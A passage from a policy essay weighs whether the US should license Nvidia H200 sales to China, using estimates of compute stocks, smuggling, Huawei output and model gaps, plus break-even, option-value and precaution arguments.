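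Multiplied together, they make a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from leading models. The gain from recipes, about 24% a year, is close to the 30% that the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gave for core learning algorithms. The remaining difference probably comes from private data, methods that help more at larger scale, and reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han left out.

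They warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. They think its main benefit was making large runs possible, by preventing training from breaking down and keeping memory use and running time within limits. A test at 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26, cannot detect that benefit. Careful selection of text also probably helps small models most, because they have less room for useless information.

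The result therefore qualifies Kaplan's statement more than it contradicts it. Some of the methods that developers credit for progress would have helped little without more compute, and some of the benefit of more compute depended on new methods. A buyer with new chips would need both the compute and the methods. It could get part of the gain by downloading free public text collections, but it would have to produce its own private and artificial data, which takes time and more compute.

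Patel and Han also see a risk that progress will slow. If selecting better text has driven progress in pretraining, those gains could run out, because the web is not growing fast enough and selecting from a fixed collection can help only so much. They did not test whether artificial data can replace web text. But much of the work of selecting text consists of training small models on different text and comparing the results, which AI systems might soon do by themselves.

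### The claim that scaling had hit a wall

In February 2026 MacCarthy, writing for Brookings, used the apparent end of scaling as an argument for selling chips. Others had said since 2024 that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's figures partly support them as far as its own models are concerned, since the loss had hardly changed since GPT-4, except with GPT-4.5. But they were wrong about capability, and Todd observes that the faster trend on Epoch AI's index began just when people were making this claim. The best score rose from 142.7 in December 2024 to 155.1 a year later, mostly through reinforcement learning.

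The claim also failed as a forecast. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply the same month MacCarthy wrote, and by June the best score on the index had risen another 7 points. Anthropic's falling loss suggests that the obstacle was specific to OpenAI rather than a limit on what compute and data can do.

The stall looked the same from outside whether the laboratory could not make use of its chips or had reached the limits of its method. In the first case, a laboratory can recover quickly once it solves the problem. A government that saw poor results from a Chinese buyer could mistake the first case for the second and conclude that chips no longer mattered.

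It might also learn of a recovery late. OpenAI voluntarily published its loss nine months after the break. Anthropic's releases lag behind its internal work by less time. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which the company released later. If a buyer published no loss figures and released its models a few months after finishing them, it could go through a similar period of rapid improvement in pretraining, and outsiders following only its benchmark scores might see nothing unusual.

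## How much a chip sale adds, and whether refusing it keeps the compute away

Checking premise 2, that a chip sale would sharply raise the buyer's compute, mostly takes arithmetic. Estimating the effect of a refusal is harder, because the buyer may smuggle chips, rent them abroad, use Chinese ones or find methods that need fewer.

### From an order of chips to a training run

An H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so developers typically get about 40% of that speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so 100,000 H200s running for that long would perform

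100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations.

Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP each. A buyer of 100,000 H200s could do that much computation in about a month, though it would also need methods and data as good as Anthropic's to train an equally good model.

| Size of training run, in FLOP | H200s needed for 100 days | For comparison |
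| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | US officials approved 43,000 chips for Baidu |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | They approved 150,000 for Tencent |
| 10^28 | 2.9 million | They approved about 880,000 for all buyers together |

If a dangerous ability needed only 10^26 FLOP, refusing to sell China H200s would come too late to prevent it. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, already has a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at about 81,000 *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the rated speed of one H100, and an H200 also counts as one. Even at 15% of their rated speed, the chips there could perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^28 FLOP would need almost as many H200s as the total number of chips Nvidia and AMD have asked to sell. A sale on the scale of those already approved could therefore make the most difference for an ability that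 needs somewhere around 10^27 FLOP, and only if one buyer brought several hundred thousand chips together.

### Many buyers and many uses

If a single laboratory had all 880,000 approved chips, it could do a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. But Washington had approved ten Chinese firms as buyers by May, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. If each firm received an equal share and used a third of it for its largest training run, that run would be about 10^26 FLOP, a thirtieth as large. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a thirtyfold difference in compute corresponds to about 12 points on Epoch AI's capability index, or ten months of progress at the current pace.

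Compute is normally split among many companies and uses. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. Tencent and Alibaba also need chips for their apps and cloud customers, so a large part of any order would go to work other than building better models. A government can't count on that split, though, because a buyer can move chips from one use to another after the sale.

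Chips that run models also help to build them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made this point in spring 2025 when it opposed the sale of 1.3 million H20s, worth about $16 billion, to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Running a model, or inference, produces the attempts that a grader scores in reinforcement learning and the artificial text that developers use to train new models.

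When a model generates text, which is called inference, its speed depends more on the chip's memory bandwidth than on its arithmetic performance, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again. IFP calculated that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, even though US regulators rated it at less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance. The 1.3 million H20s were therefore equivalent to about 200,000 H100s by the regulators' rating, but to nearly 1.6 million for inference. IFP wanted regulators to limit memory bandwidth as well, and the January 2026 rule does so.

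### The Chinese and American stocks

Estimates of China's compute stock differ mainly because they count different things. The CSIS projection of 4.6 million chips at the end of 2025 counts slow and fast chips equally. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of its AI compute, because it depends on slower chips. Epoch AI gives a lower figure, just over 5%, for the leading chips Chinese companies had bought by the end of 2025.

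Smuggling explains most of the difference between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000. Together these come to roughly 2 million, or about 9% of a world total of some 22 million. The United States had about three-quarters of that total, or 16.5 million.

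| | H100-equivalents | The 880,000 approved chips as a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's stock, end of 2025 | 2 million | 44% |
| US stock, end of 2025 | 16.5 million | 5% |
| Colossus 2, the largest US data centre | 1.2 million | 76% |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | 100% |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million | 4% |

These shares count each approved chip as one H100. AMD's MI325X is faster, but the licensing rule limits it to about a third more than an H100. The first row is the least certain, because smuggling could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which would make the approved chips equal to between 31% and 59% of the Chinese stock. The stocks are also growing fast. By the end of 2026, Huawei's output alone will have raised China's to about 2.9 million, so the approved chips will equal at most 30% of it, and less than 3% of the American stock.

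A 44% increase is a lot of chips, but it would put China only about a month and a half ahead of schedule if effective compute there normally grows between 12-fold and 25-fold a year, the two rates used earlier. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell would have put it four or five months ahead.

These figures are averages for a whole country. A single laboratory would gain eight to eleven months if its stock of chips rose tenfold. An approval for 150,000 chips could produce that increase for a laboratory that had about 17,000. So the size of the jump depends more on who gets the chips than on the national total, but the January 2026 rule caps only the total.

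### Who would reach a threshold first

If compute alone decides which developer first reaches a dangerous ability, that developer will almost certainly be American. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre has about fourteen times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, and China would have to pool more than half of the AI computing power it had at the end of 2025 to match it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice the entire approved sale. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, or 44% roughly every three months.

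So the approved sales would mainly shorten the time between an American laboratory's discovery and a Chinese one's, which is the warning Washington gets. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3 the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A month and a half is half of the first gap and about a quarter of the second.

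These gaps cover only released models. American laboratories have better models that they haven't released, and Chinese laboratories may too, so the real gap could be longer or shorter. Three months is also shorter than we would expect from the difference in compute. The American stock of compute was about eight times the Chinese stock at the end of 2025, and at the growth rates above, an eightfold difference in effective compute corresponds to a gap of eight to ten months. Something other than the chips in China is making up the difference, and the obvious candidates are chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, good methods of their own, and copying.

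The American lead could also provide no warning. A laboratory might find a dangerous ability and not disclose it, or the American developers might all slow down while a Chinese developer carried on. A six-week pause by all the American developers would use up half of a three-month lead. In either case, a sale that shortened the lead by another six weeks would matter more than it would now.

### Smuggled and rented chips

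Refusing a licence keeps chips out of China only if they don't get there some other way. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement to the same hearing, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

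Huang gave the senators no estimate of the number, which Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, considers the main thing the hearings should have established. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire describes how easily Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, got those chips. In November 2023, three weeks after Washington extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies everywhere, a new Singapore entity became Megaspeed's owner. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, with Alibaba as its main customer.

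Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers after Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that is under US sanctions. Nobody needs a licence to sell to Aivres, because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found only about 86,000. Huang says he did not believe the company was diverting chips to China, and nobody has shown where the other 50,000 or so went.

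Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents comes from two calculations. One starts from known cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which add up to almost 300,000. Most are allegations that no court has tested. In the largest, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. Epoch reduced that total to allow for errors, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The other calculation multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each seems to sell, which gave about 700,000.

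The first calculation depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. The researchers based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the difference of roughly $3 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 170,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone.

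By these estimates, smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to tighter controls, which gave buyers more reason to smuggle. This is fair evidence that smuggling replaces some of the chips a refusal blocks. But smugglers would have to nearly triple their 2025 volume to replace 880,000 refused chips on top of what they already bring in.

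Prices suggest that buyers in mainland China can't get nearly as many AI chips as they want. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, about three times the price a year earlier. Dealers clearly have banned chips to sell, since servers with the newer Blackwell chips, which are still banned, cost more than 20 million yuan. Some of the rise in price may come from the worldwide shortage of AI chips.

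Better enforcement could reduce the leak. IFP recommends building a location check into each chip. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is within a certain distance. The check would be precise enough to tell which country a chip is in. Nvidia has introduced its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence.

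Chips rented abroad are easier to control, because the owner can cut off a customer's access. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them, and there seems to be no good public figure for how much compute Chinese firms rent. If the November 2026 rule on rentals works, it may reduce Chinese laboratories' compute more than refusing to sell H200s would, but it is too new to have shown results.

### Chinese-made chips

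Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100. The year's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. The approved sale is for almost exactly that number of chips, so it would give China about as much additional computing power as Huawei's production for the year.

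Huawei's main problem is memory. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. China makes little of it, and US controls block imports. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign HBM that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Half use slower memory, so they are suited mainly to processing a user's prompt, not generating the answer. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has also relied on foreign-made processors. IFP reports that it used shell companies to buy more than two million from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's.

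The Council on Foreign Relations goes further in an earlier article on China's AI chip deficit, claiming that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of what Nvidia is producing this year. The article's estimate that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 is more plausible. At this year's rate, Huawei would need almost three and a half years to match them.

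A laboratory can still do a good deal with Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. That claim is at least arithmetically plausible. If each accelerator was half as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed, the cluster could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, close to the upper limit for most of this year's Claude models. Huawei may even compete on price for running models. If a high-end Ascend 950 costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it supplies about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

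Critics of the controls, including Huang, say that refusing to sell American chips speeds up China's chip industry. That seems unlikely in the short run. Huawei already has plenty of customers, and a memory shortage keeps it from making more chips, so it could hardly sell more if the H200 disappeared from the market. The critics have a better case over five or ten years, because a protected market gives Chinese memory makers a reason to expand and forces engineers to fix the Chinese chips' software, which Epoch AI describes as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, so ample supplies of H200s would relieve some of that pressure.

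How fast China's chip output grows also depends on export controls on chipmaking machines. McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The act would ban sales to China of a type of Dutch lithography machine that Chinese chip factories still rely on. If a government refused to sell China chips but allowed sales of the machines for making them, it would encourage Chinese production without limiting it.

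### Better methods and copying

Chinese laboratories can also make up for missing chips with more efficient methods. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, two and a half months of progress has the same effect as a 44% increase in compute. Refusing a sale still sets the buyer back, because it would have had the better methods anyway and would have used them on more chips. But as methods improve, the buyer can reach a given capability with fewer chips, so a refusal delays that capability and can't prevent it for good.

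Copying, by contrast, helps only a laboratory that is behind. In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of finding out how to produce good answers. The developer can do this over the internet with no chips beyond those it needs for its own training, so chip controls barely hinder it. But nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet, or one that its owner keeps private. Distillation therefore can't make a laboratory the first to cross an unknown threshold, though it can help a follower cross soon afterwards.

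The gap in cybersecurity is twice the general one, perhaps partly because American models' hacking abilities are harder to copy. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and the Fable models that anyone can use have strong safeguards against hacking, so their answers are less useful to a copier. If so, American laboratories can lengthen the warning time for the most dangerous abilities by limiting access to them, whatever the US government decides about chips.

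### Whether the controls have worked so far

The controls have worked quite well when measured in chips. 何 reports that the United States received 72% of the world's new AI compute between 2022 and mid-2026, and 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap is growing. American companies' enormous spending explains part of it, but Chinese firms had money to spend too, and DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Just a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would give Chinese firms 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025.

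The controls look much less successful when measured by models, since the gap that Graylin describes narrowed to a few months while they were in force. Anthropic's hope that stricter enforcement could open up a lead of 12 to 24 months seems optimistic. If the controls had kept out every smuggled chip, China's stock at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million, a difference of roughly two months at the usual growth rates. Cutting off rented chips might add a few more months. Even a 12-month lead would also require enforcement to stop most of the copying, or the American lead in compute to keep growing for years.

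CSIS argues that controls have more effect as the compute needed for a leading model rises. Anthropic's fairly small training runs count against this argument, but it could still prove right. A laboratory needs a large stock of chips for months to run experiments, do reinforcement learning and generate synthetic data, and that many chips are hard to acquire through smuggling.

The disagreement matters for the argument from a sudden jump because the two measures apply to different thresholds. The controls make it much harder for a Chinese laboratory to develop a dangerous ability that depends on an enormous amount of compute in one place. But if the ability depends on a method that others can copy, Chinese laboratories will probably have it within months, with or without H200s.

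### Beijing's own refusal

In late 2026, the Chinese government was keeping more H200s out of China than the American government was. AsiaOne, citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing wants to depend less on American technology and would not approve large imports. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

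Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and wanted them to run their models on Chinese chips where possible. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000. That would raise China's end-of-2025 stock by a tenth at most and put it two weeks ahead of schedule. Beijing's plan would undo some of the benefit of splitting an order among many uses, because nearly all the H200s would go into building models.

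Debate about the H200 alone leaves out the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington. Chinese firms have ordered more than 3 million of these cards. At list price, the order is worth more than $35 billion, over twice the value of the H20 order that IFP opposed.

IFP objected in 2025 that every chip Nvidia makes for China takes up factory capacity that American buyers want. The chips in Hong Kong have used up that capacity without giving anyone any compute. They are also the nearest thing to a ready-made jump in China's supply. If Beijing changed its mind and let them all in, China's compute stock would grow by about a fifth once its data centres had installed them, and Washington could not block them by refusing a licence.

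## Weighing an uncertain jump against the gains from selling

Premise 5 is that refusing a sale lowers the risk at an acceptable cost. Testing it requires weighing the gains from selling, which Nvidia reports every quarter, against a harm that nobody has ever observed, so a government that considered only measurable effects would always allow the sale.

### What the sales are worth

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave investors the figure on a call in which she also said that shipments had ended. At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 H200s. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' count of 600,000 in storage in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia recorded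 most sales of those chips in other quarters or has yet to record them.

At that quarter's pace, sales to China would bring in $9.6 billion a year. The United States as a whole would gain less, because part of the money pays foreign suppliers such as TSMC. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter, so about three-quarters of its revenue remained after the cost of making its products. If Chinese sales are as profitable as the rest, about $7.2 billion of the $9.6 billion would remain after those costs, and some of that would belong to foreign shareholders.

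A sale to China also adds little to Nvidia's income if another customer would have paid for the same factory output. AI chips are scarce worldwide, so this is probably true of at least part of the sales. If Nvidia could sell the same output elsewhere for 10% less, refusing the Chinese sales would cost it about $1 billion a year. If nobody else wants H200s now that newer chips exist, and the factories can't easily switch to making the newer ones, refusing would cost the full $7.2 billion.

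The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security protects only customers in the United States from this displacement. A data centre in Japan, or an American company's data centre in Europe, could still wait longer for its chips.

The government charges a 25% import duty on the chips, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). On sales of $2.4 billion, the duty comes to $600 million if customs officials value the chips at their sale price. Adding this to the revenue would count it twice. If Nvidia absorbs the duty, the money moves from its shareholders to the Treasury, and if it raises prices to cover the duty, Chinese buyers pay it but the extra money is already part of Nvidia's revenue. The duty also gives the government a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to security. MacCarthy's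 essay for Brookings notes that some commentators consider it an illegal fee for a licence.

Another argument for selling is that Chinese revenue pays for research that keeps American chips ahead. The licensed sales made up only 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter. Nvidia spent $9.2 billion on all its operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, nearly twelve times its revenue from the licensed sales. It is not short of money for research, though it might still spend less on a new design if it expected fewer customers. The argument was stronger a few years ago. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, when the company was far smaller.

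Market share could be worth more than any of this in the long run, and it is the hardest gain to measure. Engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips tend to keep buying them, and MacCarthy fears that shutting Nvidia out would leave the best customers to Chinese suppliers. But Washington can't secure that market by granting licences, because Beijing is itself limiting imports of the H200. China was also trying to replace American chips before there was a complete ban. Nvidia could still sell the H20 there in February 2025, when, according to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028.

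Nvidia no longer seems to count on the Chinese market, since its forecast for the next quarter includes no licensed sales there. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

A round estimate of $10 billion a year is therefore generous for the total benefit to the United States now, but it could be too low if a foothold in China is worth tens of billions later.

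### A break-even sum

Suppose that the harm people fear would cost $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. Selling breaks even when

added chance of the loss × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The break-even increase in risk is one in a thousand, or 0.1 percentage points. If a year of sales raises the chance of the loss by more than that, the expected loss is greater than the gains from selling.

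Nobody can judge directly whether a sale adds one chance in a thousand or one in ten thousand. It is easier to split the chance into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Say there is a 10% chance that a jump is within reach, meaning that it lies somewhere in the range of compute that Chinese laboratories could soon have. If it does, say there is a 5% chance that this sale makes the difference between a buyer reaching it and not reaching it. And if the sale does make the difference, say there is a 20% chance that harm on the scale of $10 trillion follows. Then

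0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

which is exactly the break-even chance. These are made-up numbers, and their use is to show how much the answer depends on each.

| Case | A jump is within reach | The sale makes the difference | The harm follows | Added chance of the loss | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| Jump less likely | 2% | 5% | 20% | 0.02% | $2 billion |
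| Jump more likely | 30% | 5% | 20% | 0.3% | $30 billion |
| Sale matters less | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.02% | $2 billion |
| Sale matters more | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.4% | $40 billion |
| Harm less likely | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.01% | $1 billion |
| Harm more likely | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.25% | $25 billion |
| All three low | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.0004% | $40 million |
| All three high | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% | $300 billion |

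The result in the last row is 7,500 times the one above it, yet a reasonable person could hold either set of views. The calculation can't settle the dispute, but it shows what each side has to believe. Someone who is sure that a jump is possible may still favour selling if American laboratories have so much more compute that one sale hardly matters, and if all the chips would go to one laboratory, even a person who thinks a jump unlikely may oppose the sale.

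Larger training runs since 2023 have mostly brought gradual gains, which suggests that a sudden jump is unlikely, though one could still occur at a scale nobody has tried. Given the number of chips, a Chinese firm also seems unlikely to reach that scale as long as Chinese firms divide them up. Hardly anything is known about how likely a jump would be to cause large-scale harm, because no AI system has yet caused harm on anything like that scale.

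Multiplying averages can also understate the risk. Suppose a government consults two experts and considers them equally likely to be right. One puts the three chances at 18%, 9% and 36%, and the other at 2%, 1% and 4%. Averaging each chance separately gives the starting values of 10%, 5% and 20%, which imply an expected loss of $10 billion. But the first expert's figures multiply to 0.58% and the second's to 0.0008%. The average of those two results is 0.29%, which implies an expected loss of $29 billion. Nearly all of that comes from the first expert, whose estimates are higher at every step. Disagreements about AI often follow this pattern, since people who expect jumps also tend to expect them to be dangerous.

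If the risk rises in proportion to the number of chips sold, as the revenue does, a small sale and a large one have the same ratio of risk to revenue. But if a jump needs several hundred thousand chips in one place, the first 10,000 add almost no risk and later shipments add most of it. That favours selling some chips over selling none, provided that the seller can stop before the buyer has enough for a jump.

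This calculation omits two effects of a sale. The sale brings forward every ordinary improvement in the buyer's AI, which adds to the harm if those improvements are dangerous even without a jump. Chinese firms and their customers also presumably gain more from the chips than they pay for them. Anyone judging the policy for the world as a whole should count that gain, though an American official might leave it out.

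### Subtracting the risk of refusal

Refusing a sale can cause harm of the same kind. If a sale adds a chance *s* of the loss and a refusal adds a chance *r*, refusing is the better choice only if

(*s* − *r*) × $10 trillion > $10 billion

Suppose there is a 1% chance that refusing to sell contributes to a serious crisis between the United States and China, and a 3% chance that such a crisis turns into a war costing $10 trillion. Then *r* is 0.03%. If *s* has its starting value of 0.1%, the difference between them is 0.07%, worth $7 billion, so the government should sell. If *s* is 0.3%, the difference is worth $27 billion and the government should refuse. If *r* is as large as *s*, refusing is a mistake even if the sales earn nothing.

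Refusing sales could also leave Washington knowing less about Chinese computing power. CSIS cites reporting that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800, because the legal chips were nearly as good as the banned ones. Under the January rule, an applicant to sell chips legally must describe the buyer's security measures and list remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries. Smugglers disclose none of this, so replacing 100,000 legal chips with 50,000 smuggled ones would reduce China's compute but make a large hidden cluster more likely.

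*r* is probably small for one more H200 licence in late 2026. Washington already bans faster chips, so Beijing would learn little about American intentions from another refusal, and it has been turning away most H200s anyway. A complete cutoff that also covered rented chips and weaker models would send a much stronger signal. Beijing's import limits make *s* small as well, because chips held in a Hong Kong warehouse aren't being used to train AI.

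### The value of waiting

The break-even calculation treats the decision as final, but a government that refuses a sale today can approve it next year. It can't recall chips already sent to China. Economists have analyzed this asymmetry in environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefits, and that an efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity to some degree. Claude Henry independently reached a related result the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, wrote that a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today, and their experimental subjects did so.

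The textbook case is a forest that its owner could clear for farming. OECD's *Quasi-option value* assumes that the owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain a plant with valuable genes. Clearing the forest would destroy the plant for good. If the owner waits and the plant turns out to be worthless, the owner can start farming then, having lost only the first few harvests. The owner should therefore clear the forest now only if the value of the crops exceeds the forest's expected value by more than the value of waiting to find out.

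*Option value* is what is gained by delaying a choice that cannot be undone until more is known. With S for the net gain from selling next year, R for the gain from refusing, and E for an average over everything the government might learn in the meantime, it is

option value = E[max(S, R)] − max(E[S], E[R])

The first term is the average result if the government learns the facts before choosing. The second is the best result it can expect if it must choose without learning them. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the difference is never negative and does not depend on risk aversion. The difference is also mathematically the same as the value a company gains from being able to postpone an investment, which works like an option to buy a share at a fixed price.

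With the starting values from the break-even sum, a sale has an expected cost of 5% × 20% × $10 trillion, or $100 billion, if a jump is within reach. The gain from the sale is $10 billion, so the net loss is $90 billion. If no jump is within reach, the sale gains $10 billion. At a 10% chance that a jump is within reach, selling and refusing both have an expected value of zero. But if the government can wait a year and find out which case it is in, it can sell in the 90% of cases where no jump is within reach and refuse in the rest. Its average gain is then $9 billion, which is the option value of waiting.

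If waiting a year loses a quarter of the commercial gain, the average falls to 0.9 × $7.5 billion, or about $6.8 billion, which is still better than deciding at once. When the government can wait, it should sell immediately only if it puts the probability that a jump is within reach below 2.7%. That threshold rises to 10% if it has to decide now.

The government would rarely learn so much in a year. Suppose it would detect a jump within reach only half the time, perhaps when an American laboratory trained a model at the same scale and published the results. If the government saw no sign of a jump, it would sell, and would sometimes be wrong. Waiting would then be worth $2.1 billion. If the government would learn nothing in a year, waiting would be worth nothing, as the OECD points out. This is a problem for the argument from a sudden jump, because the less warning a jump would give, the less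 a government gains by waiting for signs of it. The argument is stronger if American laboratories, which have more compute, are likely to reach the jump first, because the government then learns from them while it waits.

The theory applies to deciding how many chips to sell as well as to all-or-nothing choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) examine cases where earlier economists thought the prospect of learning might justify a larger commitment now. They conclude that such exceptions exist but are special and probably unimportant in practice.

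For chips, the weaker assumption is that only selling is irreversible. A Chinese laboratory that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not switch back to American ones. If waiting a year cost three-quarters of the commercial gain, the government should sell at once if the probability of a sudden jump were below 7.7%, up from 2.7%. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions is hard to recover but warming is also hard to reverse. Washington will also be able to sell later only if Beijing is still willing to buy.

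An H200 will sell for less next year as it ages, which raises the cost of waiting. It will also matter less as newer chips arrive and China's stock grows, so the effects of selling it are less permanent than those of clearing a forest. A mistaken sale in 2026 will therefore matter less each year, provided nothing goes wrong first.

Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the case for holding back can disappear when committing is the only way to learn, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Similarly, Washington has to allow some chip sales to a Chinese buyer to find out whether the buyer will resell the chips or lend them to the army. A few thousand chips would be enough for that test, but selling them would reveal nothing about a jump in AI capability, which American laboratories are better placed to discover.

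### Precaution and very large losses

Some people reject calculations that multiply invented probabilities. The precautionary principle, in its common form, is that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm. Stricter versions require anyone proposing a risky action to show that it is safe. They would forbid the chip sale until Nvidia had shown that the added computing power could not cause a jump, which nobody could do.

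The economist Martin Weitzman gave precaution a mathematical basis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He considers risks for which past knowledge can't put a tight limit on how bad the damage might be. The probability of extreme losses then falls slowly as the losses grow, which gives the distribution a fat tail. Weitzman concludes that the fat tail can easily matter more than *discounting*, which means giving less weight to costs further in the future.

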